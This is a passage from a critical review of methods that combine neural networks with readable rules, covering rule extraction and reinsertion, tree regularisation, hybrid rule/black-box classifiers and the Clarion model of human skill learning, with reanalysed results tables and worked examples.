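In *From MLPs to Logic* (2026), Alsowail, Ho and Mackie extracted rules from an ordinary network trained on medical data and built a second network out of them. They fitted a decision tree to the first network's outputs, which gave 14 rules for breast cancer and 31 for diabetes. A compiler then turned the rules into the second network's units. Each condition becomes a unit that returns 1 if a measurement passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. Units for "and" multiply their inputs, and units for "or" compute $a + b - ab$.

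The researchers then looked for rules they could do without. They removed every single rule, pair and triple from the breast cancer set, which made 469 variants, and also ranked the rules by Shapley values. These are the accuracies, with the number of rules in brackets:

| Model | Breast cancer | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| All extracted rules | 0.89 (14) | 0.72 (31) |
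| Rules with the highest Shapley values | 0.92 (4) | 0.73 (8) |

The network was more accurate with fewer rules than with all of them, which looks like noise removal but may be partly due to how the rules were compiled. Every path in a decision tree begins with the same test, so all the rules from one tree must share a feature. Two of the breast cancer rules have a single condition each, one on texture and the other on fractal dimension, so they cannot both be complete paths. They would make sense at the end of a rule list, but the compiled network appears to apply all the rules at once, in which case such broad rules would conflict with the others. Removing them would then correct a problem that the compilation introduced. Removing three rules together, including one of these two, also raised accuracy to 0.92.

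The improvement is small. The published accuracies are consistent with a test set of 171 patients, so the rise from 0.89 to 0.92 means five or six more correct diagnoses. The researchers also appear to have tested the removals on the same patients, which favours whichever variant happened to suit those patients.

Alsowail and colleagues define fidelity but do not report it. Based on the limits derived earlier from two accuracies, it is between 0.86 and 0.98 for the four breast cancer rules, and between 0.50 and 0.96 for the eight diabetes rules. Although a doctor can trace any prediction of the second network to a rule, they should therefore not assume the first network would have made the same prediction.

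The second network also stays as compiled, because the rules are fixed and Alsowail and colleagues describe no further training. This leaves out the step that could recover what the rules lost. The network's threshold units, as written, would also be hard to train. They jump from 0 to 1 at the threshold and are flat everywhere else, so small adjustments don't change the output and training has no gradient to follow, although the researchers describe the units as differentiable.

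### Wrong rules and random rules

Rules that come out of a network can be wrong, because the network was wrong or because extraction distorted it. Garouani and colleagues tested in 2025 what happens when wrong rules go in. They inserted rules into the first layer of a three-layer network, for census data on income and for splice junctions. The income rules came from a decision tree and the splice-junction rules from experts, so neither set came out of a network. These are the accuracies in percent:

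| Share of data used for training | Inserted rules | Income | Splice junctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | None | 85.52 | 94.37 |
| 70% | Correct | 85.85 | 94.65 |
| 70% | Wrong | 84.13 | 92.42 |
| 30% | None | 83.62 | 91.62 |
| 30% | Correct | 85.07 | 93.04 |

With plenty of data, correct rules made almost no difference. The gain on splice junctions was about three of the 957 test sequences, and Garouani and colleagues report no measure of chance variation. With less data, correct rules recovered more than half of what the network had lost on income and about half on splice junctions. The income result may be flawed, because if the decision tree learned its rules from the larger training set, those rules contained information from cases that were meant to be withheld from the network.

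Wrong rules lowered performance by one to two points even with plenty of data, so training did not fully undo their effect. Garouani and colleagues do not describe how the rules were wrong, and they did not try wrong rules with little data, where the harm should be greatest. They also set out to study incomplete rules but report no separate result for them. The splice-junction experiment may partly fill this gap. If its "correct" rules are the ones that come with the dataset, they are far from complete, since Towell and Shavlik found that they classify only 61% of sequences correctly.

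In 1993, Towell and Shavlik had damaged rules on purpose and found that the harm could be much worse. They used the MONK problems, for which the true rules are known. In the second problem, a figure belongs to the class if exactly two of six properties hold. They altered the rule in 15 ways before inserting it into the network, and in seven cases the network could not learn even its training examples. Swapping one correct condition for an irrelevant one was enough to cause this failure. A network with random starting weights learned the same problem reliably from 47% of the possible figures. They had hoped that a network given a wrong rule would still do as well as this one, but it got stuck in a state that no small change to the weights could improve.

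An inserted rule can also help for reasons that have nothing to do with its content. Dash (2026), in *BIRDNet*, searched biological data for rules such as "if gene A is highly active, so is gene B" and gave each rule a hidden unit connected only to those two genes. He then trained two kinds of control network. One kept the pattern of connections but shuffled the genes, and the other paired genes at random. The scores below are areas under the ROC curve for the two datasets with the largest differences:

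| Dataset | Mined rules | Shuffled genes | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colon cancer | 0.958 | 0.978 | 0.982 |
| Breast cancer | 0.947 | 0.962 | 0.970 |

On the other four datasets, all three networks scored at least 0.996. The real rules never improved prediction, and they made it worse on the two datasets above. This is likely because when A nearly always implies B, B adds little to the information the network gets from A, while two unrelated genes together provide more. Dash concludes that the rules make the network readable but not more accurate.

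This is consistent with the harm from wrong rules in the other experiments. Dash's rules relate genes to one another, not to the type of cancer, so shuffling them cannot point the network to the wrong answer. His controls do show that a gain over a standard network is weak evidence that the rules themselves helped. Garouani and colleagues would need to test a network with shuffled rules of the same size to rule out a benefit from the added structure alone.

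### Do later rounds help?

RuleNet and PROPEL both repeated the cycle several times, producing new rules or programs each time. RuleNet covered more of its training strings after later projections, but each projection also allowed one more rule, which could explain the improvement. The median lap times of PROPEL's programs improved over several rounds. Each new program also provided new information, because it drove differently and encountered new situations.

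A bank with a fixed set of past applications has no such source. None of the work on ordinary classifiers described here measures a second round. KBANN's chain ends with extraction. In 1993, Towell and Shavlik were developing a version that alternates between training and rounding the weights into groups. They expected it to keep the network readable throughout, but gave no results. The debugging loop from Ciatto and colleagues is only a proposal, and the clinical pipeline stops after one pass.

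Repeatedly extracting rules and putting them back into the network will probably achieve little by itself. If the first extraction already finds the best rules that the rule language allows, further training moves the network away from those rules to fit the details they leave out, and the next extraction removes those details again. Making progress requires changing something between rounds, such as the number of rules or the available cases, or having a person correct a rule. A fair test would include a second network trained for just as long without inserted rules, because the extra training alone could improve accuracy.

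## Can a network and its rules be trained together or share the work?

A loop that extracts rules from a network and reinserts them works on the network and the rules in separate stages. Two other designs use both at once. One trains the network so that short rules can describe it. The other uses rules for the cases they handle well and the network for the rest, so the rules don't have to describe the whole network.

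### Penalising long decision paths

Wu, Hughes and colleagues introduced tree regularisation in *Beyond Sparsity* (2017). Regularisation adds a penalty to the training loss for an unwanted property, often large weights. Here the unwanted property is behaviour that a person would struggle to reproduce step by step. The method fits a decision tree to the network's current yes/no outputs and counts how many tests each case goes through before it reaches a leaf. The average over a set of training cases is the penalty $\Omega(W)$:

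$$\text{loss} = \text{prediction error} + \lambda\,\Omega(W)$$

Here $W$ stands for the network's weights, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the bank's tree tests missed payments, then debt, then time in the job. Of 20 applicants, 8 reach a leaf after one test, 6 after two and 6 after three. The average path length is (8 + 12 + 18)/20 = 1.9. Rare cases hardly affect this average. A branch with ten tests that applies to 1% of applicants adds only 0.1, so a small group can get very long explanations even when the average is low.

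A short tree is useful only if it matches the network. A follow-up, *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (2019), therefore keeps the tree's accuracy setting fixed, so the tree has to model the network well. The penalty then falls only if the network becomes simpler.

The penalty is hard to train with because a small change in the network's weights usually leaves the tree unchanged and occasionally changes it abruptly. Wu and colleagues therefore train a second, small network to predict the path length from the first network's weights. This prediction changes smoothly with the weights, so it provides a gradient for training.

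### Rules as soft boxes

In *Global Explanations with Decision Rules*, Nanfack, Temple and Frénay (2021) let the rules and the network adapt to each other during training, which they call co-learning. They criticize related methods for needing a list of rules, or of regions to explain, before training starts.

A rule that sets a lower and an upper limit on each feature describes a box. "Income between 20,000 and 35,000 and debt between 40% and 60%" is a rectangle, for example. Hard edges would give training no useful gradient, so Nanfack and colleagues soften them with the logistic function. If a feature $x$ has the limits $a$ and $b$, its degree of membership is

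$$\sigma_\eta(x - a)\,\bigl(1 - \sigma_\eta(x - b)\bigr) $$

Here $\sigma_\eta$ is the logistic function, and its steepness $\eta$ sets how sharp the edges are. In practice, $\eta = 20$ is enough. At that value, if the upper limit is far away, a case 0.1 units below the lower limit has a membership of 0.12, and a case 0.1 units above it has 0.88.

Each box also contains a bell curve, which the soft edges cut off at the sides. This turns the box into a probability distribution that can generate new cases. Each class has two to four boxes, and the box model classifies a case by comparing how probable it is under each class's boxes. Training alternates between the two models:

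1. Draw new cases from the boxes, ten times as many as there are training cases.
2. Train the network for one pass through the data, using both the true labels and the boxes' class probabilities for the new cases.
3. Replace the training labels with the network's outputs.
4. Calculate how far each box accounts for each relabelled case, then move the boxes' centres, spreads and edges in 100 small steps to improve the fit.
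5. Return to step 1.

The network's loss in step 2 has two terms:

$$\lambda\,\ell(y, p_\theta) + (1 - \lambda)\,D_{\text{KL}}(p_\beta \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

The first term is the usual error on the true labels $y$. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the boxes' class probabilities $p_\beta$ and the network's $p_\theta$. The gradient of this loss updates only the network. Step 4 updates the boxes with a separate gradient, based on how well they fit the relabelled cases.

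Nanfack and colleagues recalculate $\lambda$ during training, choosing the value that makes the combined gradient as short as possible. Suppose the gradient is (3, 0) for the labels and (0, 1) for the boxes. The method then sets $\lambda$ to 0.1, and the combined gradient is (0.3, 0.9). A small step against it reduces both losses by the same amount, even though the first gradient is three times as long as the second. If the two gradients point in opposite directions, the combined gradient is zero, because no small step can reduce both losses.

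The method trains the network for only one pass per round because the boxes could not be updated fast enough if the network changed too quickly. If a box's lower limit crosses its upper limit, the method resets them to 0.2 apart around their midpoint. It also adjusts boxes that overlap.

### What co-learning changes

Boxes with limits on 20 or 40 features are too long to read, so the final explanation is a decision tree trained on the finished network's outputs. Nanfack and colleagues tried trees that test the original features and trees that test the boundaries of the boxes. They compared both with a tree trained to imitate an ordinary network. These are averages over ten repetitions, in percent:

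| Dataset | Fidelity, ordinary network | Fidelity, co-learned, features | Fidelity, co-learned, boxes | Accuracy, ordinary network | Accuracy, co-learned network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 96.0 | 96.5 | 96.2 | 91.0 | 90.7 |
| German credit | 77.3 | 81.5 | 81.3 | 74.8 | 75.7 |
| Ionosphere | 87.3 | 88.9 | 90.3 | 90.6 | 91.0 |
| Gamma rays | 93.3 | 95.6 | 93.2 | 82.8 | 80.6 |
| Diabetes | 88.4 | 92.0 | 88.9 | 75.4 | 73.1 |
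| Waveform | 80.3 | 80.9 | 80.5 | 86.2 | 86.0 |
| Wine | 89.2 | 89.7 | 92.8 | 97.5 | 96.9 |

With the original features, fidelity rose on all seven datasets, by 1.9 points on average. The gain exceeded the standard deviation across repetitions only on German credit, gamma rays and diabetes. With the boxes, fidelity fell slightly on gamma rays, although Nanfack and colleagues report an improvement on every dataset. The network's accuracy fell by about two points on gamma rays and diabetes and changed by less than one point on the other datasets.

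Co-learning did not make the explanatory trees better classifiers, and trees on the original features became less accurate on five of the seven datasets. Fidelity rose because the network became easier to imitate. This helps someone who wants to understand the network, but not someone who only wants a good readable classifier.

On the gamma-ray data, such a person would not need the network. A decision tree learned directly from the labels was 82.7% accurate, about the same as the ordinary network and two points better than the co-learned one. The experiment also didn't include a comparison with another kind of penalty, such as tree regularisation, so it doesn't show that the boxes were necessary.

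Nanfack and colleagues also showed rules from two medical problems to one doctor. He had reservations about two of the nine rules he commented on, because he expected them to test other features. His approval of the other seven shows that they fit medical knowledge, but not that they fit the network.

### Rules first, network second

A few rules may not be enough to describe a whole network without losing accuracy, but they may be enough for many of the cases it handles. Wang (2019), in *Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute*, trains rules to take over those cases. The resulting hybrid rule set labels a case positive if it satisfies any positive rule. Otherwise, it labels the case negative if it satisfies any negative rule. If no rule applies, the black box classifies the case.

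Training needs only the black box's outputs on past cases, together with the true labels. The method looks for the rules that minimise

$$\text{error} + \theta_1 \times \text{number of rules} - \theta_2 \times \text{coverage}$$

Here the error is that of the whole system, including the cases left to the black box. Wang calls the coverage "transparency".

Suppose the bank considers the rule "if missed payment, refuse", with $\theta_1$ at 0.005 and $\theta_2$ at 0.1. The rule covers 400 of 1,000 applicants and is wrong about 85 of them, compared with 75 for the model. Adding it raises the error by 0.010 and brings a penalty of 0.005 for the extra rule, but the credit for coverage is 0.040, so the bank adopts it. If $\theta_2$ were 0.02, the credit would be only 0.008 and the bank would keep using the model. $\theta_2$ sets how much accuracy the bank will give up for readability. At 0.1, the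 bank accepts up to one extra error for every ten decisions that move from the model to a rule, not counting the penalty for the rule itself.

The search starts with no rules and adds or removes one at a time. Each step is meant to reduce the number of rules, increase coverage or correct a misclassified case. Early on, the search sometimes accepts a worse set of rules to avoid getting stuck.

Wang measured how many cases rules could take over without any loss of accuracy. The black boxes were three kinds of tree ensemble for tabular data and a neural network for restaurant and other reviews:

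| Prediction | Random forest | AdaBoost | XGBoost | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juvenile delinquency | 82% | 61% | 78% | – |
| Credit card default | 91% | 89% | 90% | – |
| Reoffending | 82% | 79% | 65% | – |
| Readmission with diabetes | 10% | 26% | 20% | – |
| Sentiment of Yelp reviews | – | – | – | 43% |

None of these systems needed more than five rules. The shares may be somewhat too high, because Wang appears to have picked the largest share from several models after measuring their accuracy on test cases.

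Beyond a certain point, having rules decide more cases lowers accuracy and requires more rules. For juvenile delinquency, accuracy stayed almost flat until rules decided about 70% of cases, then fell quickly as the number of rules grew. When rules decided every case, they were about as accurate as ordinary readable models.

### How much accuracy coverage can cost

Wang also applied the method to 51,228 medical crowdfunding campaigns, predicting which would raise less than 10% of their target. A neural network that used daily data from the first week had an accuracy of 0.96. The hybrid's rules used only information available at launch. In one version, seven rules decided 82% of campaigns, and overall accuracy fell to 0.77.

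The system therefore made 23 errors per 100 campaigns instead of 4. These totals mean that the rules were right about at most 77% of the campaigns they decided, while the network would have been right about at least 95% of them. But the rules give an answer a week earlier, which may matter to a patient who needs another source of money.

The printed rules also show that the search did not find the best set. One rule predicts failure if the campaign starts before the 18th of the month. Another predicts failure if it starts before the 6th and two further conditions hold. The first rule already covers those cases, so removing the second would have improved the score without changing any output. A reader can at least notice this, and ask why the day of the month should matter so much.

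*Hybrid Predictive Model* (Wang and Lin, 2019) extends the method and compares it with readable models that decide every case. On juvenile delinquency data, two rules replaced XGBoost for more than 80% of cases, and the hybrid was 90.6% accurate, compared with 90.4% for XGBoost alone and 88.6% for the best tree or rule-based model.

The results on census income are less favourable. Two rules decided 71.6% of cases and AdaBoost decided the rest, with a combined accuracy of 85.0%. C4.5, the standard tree learner, also reached 85.0%, with fewer than 30 leaves and no black box. The hybrid's rules are shorter than the tree, but the hybrid is no more accurate and leaves more than a quarter of its decisions unexplained.

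### Dividing a network in rounds

*Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes "route, interpret and repeat", a method that divides an image network's work among several readable models called experts. The method first translates the network's internal features into named concepts, such as a bird's leg colour. The experts then classify images from these concepts and explain their classifications with logical formulas.

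In the first round, a selector uses an image's concepts to compute the probability that the first expert should handle it, and the expert handles the image if that probability is at least 0.5. The two train together, so the expert learns to match the original network on the images the selector sends. The selector also has a target share of images to send, because otherwise it could send only a few easy ones.

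Ghosh and colleagues build a separate model for the images that the expert doesn't handle. They subtract the expert's output from the network's and retrain the network's last layers to reproduce the difference on those images. The result is called the residual network.

In the second round, the residual network becomes the new black box. A second selector and expert learn to divide the remaining images, while the first selector stays fixed. If the first selector gives an image a probability of 0.3 and the second gives it 0.8, the image goes to the second expert, and its weight in that expert's training is (1 − 0.3) × 0.8 = 0.56. Another residual network learns what is left. The rounds end when the experts cover at least 90% of images or the residual network's accuracy falls below 70%. For chest X-rays, the targets for the three experts were 60%, 20% and 15%.

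The last three rows below give the area under the ROC curve, and the others give accuracy:

| Task and network | Original network | Coverage of the experts | Experts | Experts with final residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, ResNet | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Birds, vision transformer | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Animals, ResNet | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Animals, vision transformer | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
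| Skin lesions, HAM10000 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Skin lesions, SIIM-ISIC | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Fluid on chest X-rays | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.86 |

The complete system, which has to handle every image, scored two to five points lower than the original network on all seven tasks, although Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the method does not compromise the network's performance. When the vision transformer was used to classify animals, the error rate rose from about 1% to 6%.

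Some of that loss comes from the residual network. If the experts' accuracy of 0.97 refers to the 94% of images they cover, the residual network must have been right on only about half of the remaining images. The original network made so few errors overall that it must have been right on most of these images, so Ghosh and colleagues' claim that it also does badly on them can hardly be true here. Sending them back to the original network would have been better.

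Compared with a single logical model that handled every image, the divided system scored higher on five tasks, with a nine-point lead on SIIM-ISIC. On HAM10000 and on animals with the vision transformer, the single model scored two points higher and left no images unexplained.

### A test on misleading backgrounds

Ghosh and colleagues also tested whether the formulas could reveal a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data for the wrong reason. They trained a network on pictures in which land birds usually appeared in front of forests and waterbirds in front of lakes or oceans. The network recognised 96% of waterbirds on water but only 67% of those on land. When it mistook one waterbird for a land bird, the expert's formula included "forest", which pointed to the shortcut.

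The formulas did not fix the problem. The researchers retrained the network with metadata normalisation, which removes information about a labelled property, here the background, from the network's internal features. They then trained new experts, which recognised 89% to 91% of waterbirds on each kind of background.

The new formulas were certain to contain no background concepts, because the method only uses concepts that it can detect with at least 70% accuracy. After retraining, it could no longer detect the backgrounds that well. The similar accuracies on land and water are therefore better evidence that the shortcut was gone.

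### Letting rules overrule an unsure classifier

Wang's design applies the rules to each case first. Wielinga and Heyninck (2025), in *Interpretable Hybrid Machine Learning Models Using FOLD-R++ and Answer Set Programming*, reverse the order. They run the classifier first and keep its answer if its confidence is above 0.6. Otherwise, they use rules learned from the same training data. The method works with any kind of classifier and doesn't change it.

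The rules come from FOLD-R++, which learns general rules with exceptions. One heart disease rule returns "absent" if a stress test has a particular result and the maximum heart rate is above 71, unless any of seven exceptions applies. To confirm the result, a reader has to check all the exceptions, some of which have exceptions of their own.

Wielinga and Heyninck tested four kinds of classifier on five medical and biological datasets, with ten random splits of each. These are average accuracies in percent for three of them, with an arrow from the classifier alone to the combined system:

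| Dataset | Rules alone | Support vector machine | Neural network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 74.3 | 63.5 → 71.3 | 80.9 → 80.2 | 79.4 → 79.4 |
| Autism screening | 93.4 | 72.6 → 94.0 | 97.5 → 97.7 | 97.4 → 96.1 |
| Breast cancer | 94.4 | 95.2 → 95.4 | 93.6 → 94.4 | 96.4 → 95.5 |
| E. coli proteins | 95.2 | 57.1 → 87.5 | 92.5 → 94.7 | 96.3 → 96.5 |
| Kidney disease | 62.0 | 91.4 → 93.1 | 95.3 → 95.5 | 100.0 → 99.9 |

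Six of the improvements were statistically significant, four of them for support vector machines. But the combined system was more accurate than the rules alone in only two of those six cases. The rules also made random forests significantly worse on autism screening and breast cancer.

The largest gains came on classifiers that had learned very little, which almost any sensible rules would have improved. On autism screening, the support vector machine had an accuracy of 72.6% and an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 84.1%. A classifier gets exactly these scores if it assigns everyone to the same class and 72.6% of people belong to that class.

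The fourth classifier, k-nearest neighbours, takes a vote among the most similar training cases. Its results did not change on any dataset, probably because the rules were never applied. With two classes and the usual five neighbours, the winning class gets at least three of the five votes, so confidence is never below 0.6.

Confidence can also be a poor guide to when a classifier needs help. In one of the published examples, the support vector machine predicted "autistic" with a confidence of 0.01. With two classes, the more probable one has a probability of at least 0.5, so 0.01 can't be the probability of the predicted class if the classifier chose the more probable one. A system that uses the wrong number as the confidence could overrule predictions to which the classifier gave a high probability.

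### Which decisions have an explanation?

When one of Wang's rules decides a case, the rule is part of the system that makes the decision, so it cannot misdescribe a separate model as a surrogate can. This advantage covers only the decisions that rules make. When a negative rule decides, the full reason also includes that no positive rule applied.

Total coverage may not show which decisions the rules make. In one of Wang's systems for juvenile delinquency, a single rule decided 78% of cases and always predicted that the young person would not offend, so the black box made every prediction of delinquency. Similarly, both rules in Wang and Lin's census example predict a low income.

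At a bank, the same pattern would give readable reasons to approved applicants, who need them least. Suppose rules approve 720 of 1,000 applicants, and the network handles the other 280 and refuses 200 of them. Coverage is 72%, but the refused applicants learn only that no approval rule applied, not why the network refused them. The bank should therefore report coverage separately for approvals and refusals.

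A rule that did not make the decision can even support the opposite one. Wielinga and Heyninck describe a tumour that a neural network correctly classified as malignant with a confidence of nearly 1, while the rules returned "benign". The system kept the network's answer but took its explanation from the rules, so the explanation supported "benign".

Ghosh and colleagues' formulas have a different limitation, which is that they don't describe how the selectors, which are neural networks, choose cases for each expert. Suppose the bank used this method and its first expert had the formula "if missed payment, refuse". The formula would apply only to applicants the selector sent to that expert, so an applicant with a missed payment might still go to the second expert and be approved.

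The experts are small neural networks too, and the method extracts a formula for each image afterwards. It keeps the concepts the expert weights most heavily, sets the others to zero and checks whether the output stays the same. If the output changes, the method keeps more concepts and tries again. This tests only the case where the other concepts are zero, so it does not prove that the formula is sufficient when they take different values.

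The formulas also depend on how well the system recognises concepts in the image. If it mistakes brown legs for grey, a formula about grey legs gives a misleading reason. On the bird task with the vision transformer, replacing 20 predicted concepts with their true values for the harder images raised the experts' accuracy from 91% to 96%, which removed more than half of their errors without any change to the experts.

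Replacing the selectors with short rules would make the routing readable, as it already is in Wang's design. It would probably also reduce coverage or accuracy, because the rules could not separate easy from hard cases as finely as a network can.

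## What does a model of human skill learning show about combining the two?

Hybrid classifiers such as Wang's send each case either to a rule or to a network. Clarion, a computer model of how people acquire skills, uses both its rules and its network for every decision and updates both based on the outcome. Ron Sun and his colleagues developed it in the 1990s, basing it on psychologists' distinction between two kinds of human learning.

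### Implicit and explicit learning in people

The psychologist A. S. Reber coined the term "implicit learning" for picking up structure in the environment without awareness, according to *Cross-cultural differences in implicit learning of chunks versus symmetries*. *Chunking or not chunking?* describes the classic experiment, in which people memorise strings of letters without knowing that the strings follow the rules of an artificial grammar. They then judge whether new strings are grammatical. Most do better than chance but can state few of the rules. In explicit learning, people deliberately test hypotheses and can report what they find.

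Several findings suggest that explicit and implicit learning are separate. The amnesic patient H.M. got better at mirror drawing over several sessions, although he did not remember doing it before. *Brain Networks of Explicit and Implicit Learning* reports that some studies have linked working memory to explicit language learning but not to implicit learning. In a 1989 study by Stanley and colleagues, people learned to control a simulated system, but their ability to explain what they were doing lagged behind their skill.

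Critics have other explanations for such findings. A person can recognise grammatical strings by remembering fragments. For example, the string NVJTVJ contains the pairs NV, VJ, JT and TV, and a new string made of familiar pairs will look right to someone who has learned no rules. How much people can report also depends on how the experimenter asks. *Disadvantageous associations* cites studies in which people could recognise or generate sequences they had supposedly learned implicitly. Even H.M.'s case is less clear than it seemed, and *Fundamental processes in sensorimotor learning* links motor skills to both explicit and implicit memory.

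In *The Interaction of Explicit and Implicit Learning*, Slusarz and Sun (2001) consider it settled that implicit processes exist, but not how extensive or important they are. Clarion has two levels by design, so a good fit to human data cannot show that people have two systems.

### A network below, rules above

Sun, Merrill and Peterson (1998), in *A Bottom-Up Model of Skill Learning*, describe a lower level that is a neural network and an upper level that is a set of if-then rules. The two work together in a loop:

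1. Both levels receive the current state, such as the readings on a submarine's instruments.
2. The network estimates the value of every possible action, and any rules that apply recommend actions.
3. Clarion combines the two and chooses an action.
4. It carries out the action and records the next state and any reward.
5. It updates the network and the rules, then returns to step 1.

The network learns by Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning. Its estimate $Q(x, a)$ is the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $x$, with later rewards counting for less. If the action brings a reward $r$ and leads to state $y$, the error in the estimate is

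$$r + \gamma \max_b Q(y, b) - Q(x, a)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. Suppose the network values a left turn at 0.50. The turn earns nothing immediately but leads to a state whose best action is worth 0.80. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, the error is 0.72 − 0.50 = 0.22, so training raises the value of the left turn.

To choose an action, Clarion adds the two levels' scores:

$$w_1 v + w_2 q$$

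Here $v$ is 1 if a rule recommends the action and 0 otherwise, $q$ is the network's value for the action, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are weights. Actions with higher totals are more likely to be chosen. Slusarz and Sun usually set the weights to 0.2 for the rules and 0.8 for the network. If the network values left at 0.50 and right at 0.55, and a rule recommends left, the total is 0.60 for left and 0.44 for right. Left is then more likely to be chosen, even though the network's value for right is slightly higher. Right would have the higher total only if the network valued it more than 0.25 above left.

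RuleNet periodically replaces its network's weights with rules, while Clarion keeps both the network and the rules. Knowledge can also move down from the rules to the network. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) describes how instructions or rules at the upper level can train the lower one. Sun and colleagues concentrated on the upward direction, from the network to the rules, because most earlier models of skill learning began with explicit knowledge and turned it into skill through practice.

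### How a success becomes a rule

Clarion creates a rule when the error defined above exceeds a threshold and no existing rule covers the step. With a threshold of 0.1, the left turn qualifies. The new rule is as narrow as possible because its conditions specify the current value of every input.

The error is large when an action turns out better than the network predicted, and it approaches zero once the network estimates the action's value correctly. A new rule can therefore record something the network has not yet fully learned.

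Clarion then widens or narrows the rule according to the rule's results. *The Action-Centered Subsystem*, by Wilson, Helie and Sun, illustrates this with a task in which people learn a repeating sequence of positions, 1 2 3 2 3 4. The first rule might be "after 1 2 3 2 3, expect 4". Widening could let the first position, and later the third, take any value, leaving "after ? 2 ? 2 3, expect 4". In the 1998 version, each widening adds one permitted value to one input, so with four positions it takes three widenings to make an input irrelevant.

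For every rule, Clarion counts positive and negative matches, which are the times that the rule's conditions held, the agent took the rule's action and the result was good or bad. It keeps the same counts for slightly wider and narrower versions. To compare two conditions $A$ and $B$ for the same action, it calculates their information gain:

$$IG(A, B) = \log_2 \frac{PM(A) + 1}{PM(A) + NM(A) + 2} - \log_2 \frac{PM(B) + 1}{PM(B) + NM(B) + 2}$$

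$PM$ and $NM$ are the positive and negative matches. Each fraction is an estimated success rate, and the added 1 and 2 stop a rule with a single success from scoring 100%. Suppose a rule has 8 positive and 2 negative matches and a wider version has 20 and 2. The third row below is an invented baseline, a rule that recommends the same action in every state:

| Condition | Positive | Negative | Estimated success rate |
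|---|---|---|---|
| Current rule | 8 | 2 | 9/12 = 0.750 |
| Wider rule | 20 | 2 | 21/24 = 0.875 |
| Every state | 30 | 30 | 31/62 = 0.500 |

Widening requires two things. The current rule must beat the baseline by a set margin, and the wider version must beat the current rule. The first gain is log₂(0.750/0.500) = 0.58 and the second is log₂(0.875/0.750) = 0.22, so Clarion adopts the wider rule if the margin is below 0.58. It then resets the counts. (Wilson and colleagues' slides misprint the last denominator, which would turn 0.22 into 1.22.)

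Clarion narrows a rule that performs poorly. If the rule had 8 positive and 12 negative matches, its estimated success rate would be 9/22 = 0.41, below the baseline. A narrower version with 7 positive and 3 negative matches would have a rate of 8/12 = 0.67, so Clarion would normally switch to it. If narrowing leaves an input with no permitted values, Clarion deletes the rule. When Clarion widens a rule, it also sets aside any narrower rules that the new one covers, and it can restore them if the wider rule later fails.

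The test does not account for chance. A wider version of the rule with 9 positive and 2 negative matches would have a rate of 10/13 = 0.77, so one extra success is enough for it to replace the current rule. An agent that keeps acting can correct such mistakes, because a rule that is too wide soon leads to failures.

### Both levels against either alone

Sun, Peterson and Merrill (1996), in *Bottom-up Skill Learning in Reactive Sequential Decision Tasks*, tested whether the two levels achieve more together than either does alone, an effect they call synergy. In a simulated maze, the agent could sense only whether a wall, an opening or the goal was to its left, to its right and in front. It trained for 60 episodes, each ending at the goal. They then counted the steps the agent needed with both levels, with only the network and with only the rules, and repeated the counts in a larger maze without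 retraining it.

These are some of the average step counts over 50 runs. In the first pair of versions, the rules decided 80% of steps if any applied. In the second pair, they had a weight of 20% in the combined score. "Refined" versions widened and narrowed their rules.

| Version | First maze, both | Network only | Rules only | Larger maze, both | Network only | Rules only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
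| Q-learning without rules | – | 149.0 | – | – | 1,681 | – |
| 80% of steps | 10.8 | 36.2 | 13.5 | 492 | 1,290 | 234 |
| 80% of steps, refined | 22.0 | 55.1 | 106.6 | 416 | 1,582 | 722 |
| 20% weight | 20.6 | 81.8 | 30.5 | 498 | 1,587 | 392 |
| 20% weight, refined | 36.3 | 67.2 | 64.7 | 761 | 2,028 | 957 |

In the first maze, the two levels together beat either one alone in all eight versions the researchers tried. Even with the rules switched off, a network trained alongside them needed fewer steps than one trained without them, probably because the rules had led it to the goal more often.

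In the larger maze, the synergy depended on refining the rules. The two levels together beat the rules alone in all four versions with refinement and lost to them in all four without it. The fastest agent used unrefined rules and no network. In the first maze, refinement made the complete system slower in every comparison. The 1996 version refined its rules without the information-gain test, so these results do not show how well that test works.

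Switching off one level shows what the finished system loses, but not how well a separate rule learner would have done. The task was also very small. The agent sensed three sides and saw at most one goal at a time, so it could receive only 20 different inputs, and a table with 20 rows could hold any fixed policy. The comparison stopped after 60 episodes, so plain Q-learning might have caught up with more training.

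In a harder test, the agent had to steer a submarine through ten randomly placed mines before its fuel ran out. Over 500 training episodes, Q-learning alone succeeded 38 times on average, while the versions of Clarion succeeded between 254 and 302 times. This is strong evidence that the rules helped learning, although the researchers did not report results for each level separately.

### Comparisons with people

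Researchers cannot switch off one level of a person's learning, and Sun and colleagues accept that they could test only indirectly what each level contributes in people. In 1998, they gave volunteers a version of the submarine task with 60 mines and changed the conditions to favour or disrupt explicit thinking.

People performed better when they described their thoughts during replays of some episodes, and worse when they sorted spoken words into categories while steering. But too much description lowered their performance. People who had to explain 15 of their 25 episodes succeeded 10% of the time, compared with 33% for those who described the normal amount.

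Clarion reproduced these effects only after the researchers adjusted it for each condition. To represent description, they made rules easier to create. They made them easier still for too much description, and harder to create for the distracting task. The match therefore shows that such changes can produce the human pattern, but not that they caused it in people.

Correlations between the human and model learning curves ranged from 0.82 to 0.91. This is weak evidence for the mechanism, because any two curves that rise steadily with practice will correlate strongly. Sun, Merrill and Peterson (1997), in *A Summary of Skill Learning Using A Bottom-Up Model*, had already obtained a correlation of 0.84 for the description condition with a different explanation. They attributed much of the benefit to rehearsing earlier episodes, which they modeled with replay, whereas the 1998 paper attributes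 it mainly to rule learning.

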